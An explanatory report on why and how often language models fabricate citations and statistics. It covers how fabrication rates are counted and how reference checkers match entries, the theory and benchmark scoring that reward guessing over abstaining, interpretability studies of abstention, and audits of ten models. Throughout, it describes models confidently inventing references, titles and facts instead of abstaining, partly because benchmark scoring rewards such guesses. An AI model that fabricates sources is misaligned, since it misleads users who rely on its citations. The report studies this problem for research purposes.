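# Fabrication risk when users request precise citations or statistics from language models

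## What counts as a fabricated citation or figure, and how it is counted

When a user asks a large language model for a particular source, such as a journal article or a court decision, or for a recent statistic, the model sometimes cites a work that does not exist or gives a number that nobody published. An invented reference usually has authors, a title, a year and a journal, and often an identifier, just as a real one would. Researchers call this fabrication or, more loosely, hallucination. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines hallucination as "a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world", which covers every kind of factual mistake. Published rates are hard to compare partly because researchers count different subsets of these mistakes.

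### How a model writes a reference

As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, a language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In their example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It answers questions the same way. The training texts contain many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

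The model generates a reference through this loop, the same way it generates any other text. After "Journal of", some words are much more likely than others, and four digits are likely where a year belongs. If training has stored the details of a famous paper in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the most likely text may well be the correct reference. Otherwise, the loop still produces text that looks like a reference, because no step in it checks a catalogue.

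This is closed-book answering, which lecture slides from Stanford (2025) describe as answering "with no access to external information". With a search-augmented model, the system fetches web results for the question and adds their text to the context. The model still composes its reference token by token, but the context contains the correct details if the search found them.

Closed-book models also have a training cutoff, the date after which their training data contains nothing, so their parameters cannot contain a paper published the following month. A model's knowledge can be less reliable even before the cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes the model's knowledge as most reliable up to August 2025, although its training data ends in January 2026.

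### Four kinds of failure

All the examples here are invented. Suppose a researcher named Okafor published an article called "Shade Trees and Street Temperature" in the *Journal of Street Forestry* in 2016.

A reference is fabricated if the cited work does not exist, as when a model cites "Hallam and Reyes (2019), Night Buses and Sleep in Port Cities" and there is no such article. If the work is real but the model gets the year, authors, venue (the journal or conference) or identifier wrong, the reference contains a metadata error, and a reader can still find the work.

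A citation can also be wrong even when every detail of the reference is correct. If the model cites Okafor for the claim that shade trees reduce asthma, but the article measured only temperature, the source does not support the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats citation accuracy as a relation between a claim and the evidence in the cited work. A database lookup cannot detect this kind of error because the work exists, so someone has to read it.

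Finally, a figure is fabricated if it has no source. For example, "Cargo-bike rentals in Lisbon rose 14.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026" is fabricated if no company, agency or researcher ever reported it. Giving a wrong number from a real table is a different mistake, closer to a metadata error.

Fabricated references are harder to distinguish from metadata errors than these examples suggest. Suppose the model gives "Shade Trees and Pavement Temperature in Humid Cities" by Lindqvist and Moreau (2017). The subject matches Okafor's, but the authors are different and the title is slightly off. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) found such cases in published survey papers and calls them chimeric references. Each element is plausible and some come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. İlter counts these as fabrications,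 but records altered metadata when an entry points to a real, identifiable work and changes only its title or an author's name. Telling the two apart takes judgement, and two careful people could classify a few entries differently.

Other researchers use different definitions. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, uses a deliberately conservative rule. It does not count a reference with missing authors or no venue as hallucinated if the information present is correct and the work is identifiable. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, counts a wrong venue, a wrong year or an invalid identifier as a hallucination. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) point out in *HALLMARK* that conferences have not settled whether a wrong venue counts.

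### What is divided by what

A fabrication rate can be calculated per reference or per answer. Suppose a model gives four answers with five references each, and three of the 20 references are fabricated. The rate per reference is 15%, but the share of answers containing a fabrication is 25% if all three are in one answer and 75% if they are in three different answers. Audits of published work can likewise report a rate per reference or per paper.

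When answers contain different numbers of references, the fabrication rate depends on how it is calculated. If one answer has two references, both fabricated, and another has eight, all genuine, pooling the references gives a rate of 2 in 10, or 20%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 50%. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked closed-book models for five or eight references at a time and reported the share of verified references both ways.

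A model can also lower its fabrication rate by offering fewer references, or none. To account for this, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, combine precision and recall. If an answer has *n* references and *v* of them are valid, precision (*P*) is *v*/*n* and recall (*R*) is *v*/*M*, capped at 1, where *M* is the median number of references across all models and requests (five, in their data). The score is the harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An answer whose only reference is valid has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33 even though nothing was fabricated. The score measures useful citation, so one minus the score is not a fabrication rate.

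Errors can also be counted by field instead of by whole reference. Rao and Callison-Burch grade up to nine fields in each entry, including title, year and pages. They separate a fabricated value, which has no traceable source, from a substituted one, which belongs to another real paper or to the wrong version of the right one. An entry with eight of nine fields correct is 89% accurate by field but incorrect as a whole. The result also depends on how strictly each field is graded. In their main count, they accept an author list if the first author's surname is right, and they also recompute the result with a stricter rule that requires every surname.

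A fabrication rate also depends on which items are left out. İlter divides by "checkable scholarly references", which excludes web pages, software, datasets and entries for which a lookup failed.

### Which databases, and what counts as a match

Checkers usually look for a cited work in open bibliographic databases. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for a document. OpenAlex also covers works without a Crossref DOI, and Semantic Scholar adds coverage in computer science and biomedicine. Theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often missing from these databases. If every missing work counts as a fabrication, searching fewer databases will produce a higher fabrication rate for the same references.

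Even a real work's title rarely matches its database record exactly, because writers drop subtitles and databases format hyphens and accents differently. So a checker computes a similarity score between the cited entry and the closest record it finds, and accepts the entry if the score reaches a cut-off. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses a weighted score of this kind, but the rules vary considerably between researchers.

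| Source | Where it searches | What it compares | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naser | Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar | Title (60%), authors (20%), year (20%) | 80 out of 100; also recomputed at 65 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Crossref, Semantic Scholar | Title (60%), authors (20%), year (15%), venue (5%) | 0.85 out of 1; from 0.60 up to 0.85 is "unresolved" |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | Crossref | Title only | 90% |
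| İlter | DOI system, arXiv, Crossref, OpenAlex | Title, then authors and a review by hand for doubtful entries | 85%; from 50% up to 85% is a partial match |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues ignore authors, year and venue because these often differ from Crossref's record for innocent reasons, such as a preprint appearing a year before the journal version. As a result, their method counts a real title with invented authors as genuine. Weighted scores can also miss fabrications. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that substitutes the title score when it cannot read the author field, so a fabricated entry with a convincing title is scored without any check of its authors.

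The middle band in two of these designs also affects the rate. Naser classifies everything below the cut-off as hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues call a reference "fabricated" only if it scores under 0.60. They report the unresolved references separately, as a mixture of real works with poor metadata and fabrications that partly resemble something else, so their fabrication rate is lower than it would be if they had classified every reference as either real or fabricated.

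İlter's procedure makes the most distinctions. If the entry has a DOI, the program looks it up and compares the registered title with the cited one. Failing that, it tries any arXiv identifier (arXiv is a preprint server), and then searches Crossref and OpenAlex. An entry with no record above 50% similarity is "not found" only if every lookup went through; if a database failed to respond, the entry is "not checked". A person then reviews the partial matches, the entries not found, and those whose identifier leads to a different work. This is slow, but it avoids treating a server outage as evidence of fabrication.

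There is no equivalent of Crossref for statistics. To compute a fabrication rate, a researcher needs the published value for each question and a tolerance that determines whether, for example, 3.2% is acceptable when the official table has 3.24%.

### Ten references and a moving cut-off

The effect of the cut-off is easy to see on ten invented references, scored with Naser's weights:

score = 60*t* + 20*a* + 20*y*

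Here *t* is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both, *a* is the overlap in authors, and *y* is the agreement in year. Each ranges from 0 to 1.

| Reference | What it is | *t* | *a* | *y* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Real works, cited correctly | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 100 each |
| E | Real work, wrong year | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| F | Real work, subtitle dropped | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
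| G | Real work, long subtitle dropped | 0.43 | 1 | 1 | 66 |
| H | Chimeric: altered title, invented authors | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 68 |
| I | Wholly invented | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| J | Wholly invented | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Three of the ten references are fabricated, so the true rate is 30%. With a cut-off of 80, five references fail (F to J) and the measured rate is 50%. With a cut-off of 65, only I and J fail, so the measured rate for the same ten references is 20%.

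A cut-off of 67 gives exactly 30%, but only because it makes two errors that cancel out, rejecting the real reference G and accepting the fabricated reference H. No cut-off sorts all ten correctly, because the chimeric reference scores higher than a real work with a shortened title. Abu Ahmad and colleagues faced the same trade-off on real data. They compared title cut-offs of 80%, 90% and 95% with a manual audit of 115 citations and chose 90%.

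### Measuring a detector

Safeguards against fabrication can act before or after the model answers. Prompt-stage detection estimates the risk from the request, so the system can search first or abstain (say that it does not know). Output-side verification checks the references or figures in a finished answer against outside records. The matching rules above are all of this second type.

The ten references also illustrate how researchers grade such detectors. The checker flags every reference below the cut-off. The detection rate is the share of fabricated references that it flags. At a cut-off of 80, it flags all three, or 100%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags, here two of seven (F and G), or 29%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here three of five, or 60%. Lowering the cut-off to 65 removes the false positives and raises precision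 to 100%, but the checker then misses the chimeric reference and the detection rate falls to 67%.

Precision depends on something outside the checker, namely the base rate, the share of fabricated references in the set. Writing *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false positive rate and *B* for the base rate:

precision = *DB* / (*DB* + *F*(1 − *B*))

A checker might detect 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones. If 300 out of 1,000 references are fabricated, it flags 270 of them along with 70 genuine ones, and its precision is 79%. If only 20 are fabricated, it flags 18 of them along with 98 genuine ones, and its precision is 16%. A tool that works well on a chatbot's raw output could therefore be wrong about roughly five out of six references it flags in mostly sound reference lists.

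Detection rate, false positive rate and precision all depend on a cut-off, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher risk score than a random good case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bad cases are fabrications for a reference checker, and requests that lead to a wrong answer for a prompt-stage detector. In the example, a low match score means high risk, and pairing each of the three fabrications with each of the seven real works gives 21 pairs. The checker ranks every pair correctly except H against G, so its AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. A detector with an AUROC that high can still have poor precision where fabrications are rare, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

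## Why a model guesses at a title it does not know

In May 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and three co-authors asked three popular chatbots, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report these answers:

| Model | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
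| DeepSeek (R1) | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The real dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

None of the models searched the web. All three titles would suit a computer scientist who studies machine learning, and ChatGPT also named the right university and was off by only one year. A checker that compares titles would reject all three. But people rarely write more than one dissertation, so a reader could still find the real one from the author's name, and a lenient grader might classify ChatGPT's answer as a metadata error.

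No model abstained. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn.

Kalai and his co-authors attribute such guesses to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of a large corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and try to remove its confident falsehoods. The explanation combines a theorem about base models with an argument about how developers grade the finished assistant.

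### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The theorem compares writing with an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call the is-it-valid problem. A program reads a statement such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" and labels it valid or erroneous. Half of the test items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are random plausible errors.

Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |*E*| be the number of possible erroneous statements and |*V*| the number of valid ones. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and erroneous otherwise. The theorem then relates the model's errors when it writes to its mistakes when it classifies:

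error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the chance that the model writes an erroneous statement. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is a falsehood with a probability above the threshold. The model writes such a falsehood more than 1/|*E*| of the time, but the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second is a true statement with a probability at or below the threshold. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. The true statements there account for only a little of it, since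 each has at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

In an invented example, 1,000 people appear equally often in real text, and each has one of 365 possible birthdays. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Every statement about those 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects their true birthdays along with the false ones. Those 200 birthdays are a fifth of the true statements, which make up half of the test, so the classifier gets 10% of the items wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated, and |*V*|/|*E*| is 1,000/364,000, or about 0.3%. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses for a fifth of the people and a guess is right one time in 365.

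In this sense, writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If no classifier can separate true birthdays from false ones, a calibrated model will write false ones. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. The proof applies to any model trained to fit the distribution of real text, whether or not it generates text one token at a time.

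### Facts that appear only once

Applying this to a real corpus requires knowing how many facts the corpus lacks. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements: four about one person, three about another, and one each about three more people. Three of the ten statements are one-offs, so the chance that the next birthday statement is about somebody new is about 30%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls the share of one-offs the "monofact rate" and gives the intuition that the more unique items a sample contains, the more unseen items remain.

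Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They use the number of facts that appear once to estimate how many never appear at all, so the facts the model gets wrong are not necessarily the ones it saw once.

The full bound subtracts some corrections. With *s* for the share of once-seen facts among *N* training examples, and |*E*| now for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it holds with at least 99% probability that

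error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

For birthdays |*E*| is 364, so the second term is 0.5%. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and the model is calibrated, the third term is 1.5% and the bound is 18.0%. With a million examples the bound drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the third term is over 90% and the bound is not useful. A bound of this kind can hardly be stronger, because the researchers also describe a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most about *s*, or 20.1% for 100 million examples.

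The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors. Real data do, which should make the error rate higher.
- Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it.
- Users ask questions from the same distribution as the training examples.
- The model is calibrated.

Calibration matters most. Pretraining pushes a model towards it, because further training would raise or lower all the probabilities above the threshold if that improved the model's predictions. Post-training optimizes for other goals and can undo this calibration. The theorem also implies that a model which makes no such errors must be badly calibrated, and developers can build one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies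 "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

The theorem extends one that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, which left out prompts and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic version of the 2024 bound gives no information once the corpus exceeds a certain size, so it leaves open whether enough data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala also have a version that does not weaken as the corpus grows, but it needs a further assumption about how regular the facts are. Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination, and largely confirmed it, according to Kalai and his co-authors.

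However, the bound does not explain fabricated references well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say they would expect few facts about publications to appear only once in the training data. Authors want people to notice their work, so its title also appears on web pages, in CVs, on publication servers and in other papers' reference lists. Yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The researchers suggest that the cause could be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data.

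This concession substantially limits how well the theorem explains fabricated citations. The theorem probably still applies to some works, such as a thesis that only one library catalogue lists. Models also fabricate more references to recent works, which have had less time to accumulate mentions. But if a title appears ten times in the training data and the model still gets it wrong, the cause is imperfect storage or recall, and counting the facts that appear only once cannot predict how often that happens.

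### When a guess earns more than "I don't know"

Post-training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Kalai and his co-authors blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right title, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining on average, so developers who choose between models by their scores will tend to favour the ones that guess.

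A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Under the rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold that the question states. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, but the *Nature* version has the correct figure.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. With *t* = 0 there is no penalty and the expected score is *p*, so any guess that might be right has a higher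 expected score than abstaining.

The researchers checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade conversations from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a partly invented answer may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

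Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that abstaining would earn no points and that they should guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
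| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini wins the first comparison on accuracy alone, even though it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would win, scoring −4.8 to o4-mini's −56.2. The last row shows how many right answers GPT-5-mini missed by abstaining. When told to guess, it answered almost every question, and its right answers rose by 6 percentage points while its wrong answers rose by 56. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, so a user who wanted a real source would have been better off with the abstentions.

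In a second experiment, the researchers tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. A developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave the safeguard out. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. It also improved accuracy when there was no penalty, because the model then chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

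Even with the rule stated, the models answered too many questions that they were likely to get wrong, though they abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

These results show that common scoring rules reward guessing, but not how much of any particular model's guessing comes from its developer's attention to leaderboards. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Web search does not remove the incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing when it is scored on accuracy alone.

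### How often leading models guess in fall 2026

One widely quoted test does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, publishes a net score in which wrong answers count against a model and abstentions do not. It also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

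hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, so it measures how the model behaves when it lacks the answer. The rates differ greatly among leading models. The table combines Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, as of early December 2026, with two of the firm's announcements, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) and "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026).

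| Model | Reasoning effort | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | December | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | December | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | November | 59% |

A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, answers six wrongly and abstains on four, its rate is 60%, because it answered wrongly on six of the ten questions it did not get right. A model that answers 30 correctly and seven wrongly and abstains on 63 has a rate of 10%, although it gave more wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the December board, at 8%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, answered 79% of the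 questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right.

Models have improved a great deal overall. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. The top score is now 67, even though the firm removed the questions that had become too easy. But abstention has not improved evenly with knowledge, and the spread between 4% and 59% suggests that it depends heavily on each developer's choices.

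AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and a model can answer every question without naming a source. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore does not show what share of its references it fabricates. The rates are relevant here because a model asked for an obscure paper can similarly either abstain or make a plausible guess.

### A paper by a familiar author

The arguments so far treat a model as a set of probabilities and scores. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for the internal mechanism that determines whether a model answers or abstains. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, and gave it the prompt "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy."

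When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Karpathy, who is well known for work on deep learning, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in that field that he did not co-write. The paper exists, so in a reference list this would be a metadata error rather than an invented title, but the model still failed to abstain when it had no reliable answer. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous member of their team, the model answered with an apology that it could not confidently name a paper.

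To find out why, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, replacing its neurons with some 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the same features in the original model.

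"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines the mechanism using questions about sport. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". A base model behaves this way because a sport is the likely continuation, even though the name gives no clue which one. When asked the same thing as a question in a chat, the model said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

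The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology. The chat format activates them, so this model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the prompt names Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers "Basketball".

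The researchers changed the features in both directions:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives words of doubt, such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
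| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually refuses |

In the Karpathy case, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers think that recognising the name was enough to stop the model from abstaining, even though it could not recall a paper by Karpathy. It then produced the most plausible title for a deep learning researcher.

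If this is right, a model is most likely to fabricate titles for moderately well-known authors. It abstains when it doesn't recognise a name and can recall the papers of very famous authors, but it may recognise a moderately well-known name without remembering the publications. Adam Kalai, a published machine learning researcher, could well be in this middle range for the three chatbots that invented titles for his dissertation. This is conjecture, because nobody traced the features of those models.

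### Recognition in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar mechanism in two smaller open models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for patterns of internal activity, called directions and much like Anthropic's features, that were active for one group and not the other.

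Some of these directions worked across all four types of entity. A "known" direction was active on "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and an "unknown" direction was active on the made-up "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men". Their activity also depended on release date. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the "unknown" direction was active more often and the "known" direction less often.

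The researchers then steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma model by adding one of these directions to its internal activity while it read the question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced them a lot. The pattern was the same but weaker in the larger Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

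They also found that adding the "unknown" direction made certain attention heads attend less to an entity's name in the prompt, even a well-known one. These heads are parts of the network that fetch facts about the entity from the position of its name. So recognition seems to affect both whether the model tries to answer and how well it can retrieve the answer.

Gemma's explicit statements were less informative than these internal signals. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. This is one reason researchers train probes on a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account.

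*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, gives a different picture of the default. It examined ten open models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each question, it compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference between the scores matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the answer scored higher than the abstention for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

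In these models, the tendency to answer built up in the earlier layers. The components that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse it. Amplifying them, even a thousandfold, barely reduced the number of unjustified answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, abstained by default, and recognizing a name overrode that default. Both accounts may be correct, since the models and methods differ and many of Nguyen's questions are unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name, such as a missing document. In both accounts, a model can contain a usable signal that it lacks the answer and still give one.

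Models also differ more in how they respond to unfamiliar names than a single mechanism would suggest. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B.

The evidence that familiarity causes false citations is therefore thin. It comes from two researchers' names in one model, which is two years old. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Newer models may well abstain for different reasons, and the interventions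 have not been repeated on any of the leading models of fall 2026. Many requests for references name a topic but no author. Familiarity with a topic might suppress abstention in the same way, but the experiments on papers tested only researchers' names.

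## Ten models asked for references, and not asked

Researchers began counting fabricated references within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The usual baseline is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short papers on 42 topics suited to first-year university students, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the UK economy. Their prompt required at least five scholarly sources per paper. They searched by hand for all 636 references and accepted one as real if they found a work with nearly the same title and authors.

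GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414. GPT-4 listed almost twice as many references per paper, so the average number of fabricated references per paper fell less steeply, from 2.9 to 1.8. The fabrication rate for journal articles dropped from 73% to 18%, but both models fabricated about 70% of the book chapters they cited (7 of 10 and 16 of 23). Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had metadata errors, mostly wrong years, volumes or page numbers.

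Both models are now several generations old. Later researchers have tested many more, and Naser also tried asking for no references at all.

### Naser's audit of ten models

Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, from March 2026, covers ten small and mid-sized models from six developers, none of which could search the web. Naser chose 101 topics in structural engineering, AI, biomedicine, and climate and environmental science, and ran each prompt three times. The prompts set three different tasks:

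- List at least eight papers on the topic from memory, either the most influential ones ("seminal") or the most significant advances of 2020–2025 ("recent").
- Choose the five most relevant papers from a supplied list.
- Explain the topic without references.

The models produced 69,557 references. At Naser's main cut-off, a match score of 80 out of 100, 41.7% were hallucinated. The table also gives the rates at the looser cut-off of 65.

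| Model | References | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
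| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini had a much lower rate than its predecessor GPT-4o-mini, but Haiku 4.5 had a higher one than Haiku 3.5. In the two families with models of different sizes, GPT-5 and Llama 4, the larger model did better.

The rate also varied by field: it was 26.6% in AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. It was 74.1% for requests for recent papers, compared with 55.0% for seminal papers.

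### Answers without references

When the models were asked only to explain the topic, none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic", because every hallucinated reference in the audit followed a request to cite.

However, the control prompt told the models twice not to cite papers, authors or references. The zero therefore shows that all ten models followed that instruction, so a user who only wants an explanation can avoid fabricated references by asking for none. It does not show how often models give references when the user doesn't mention them.

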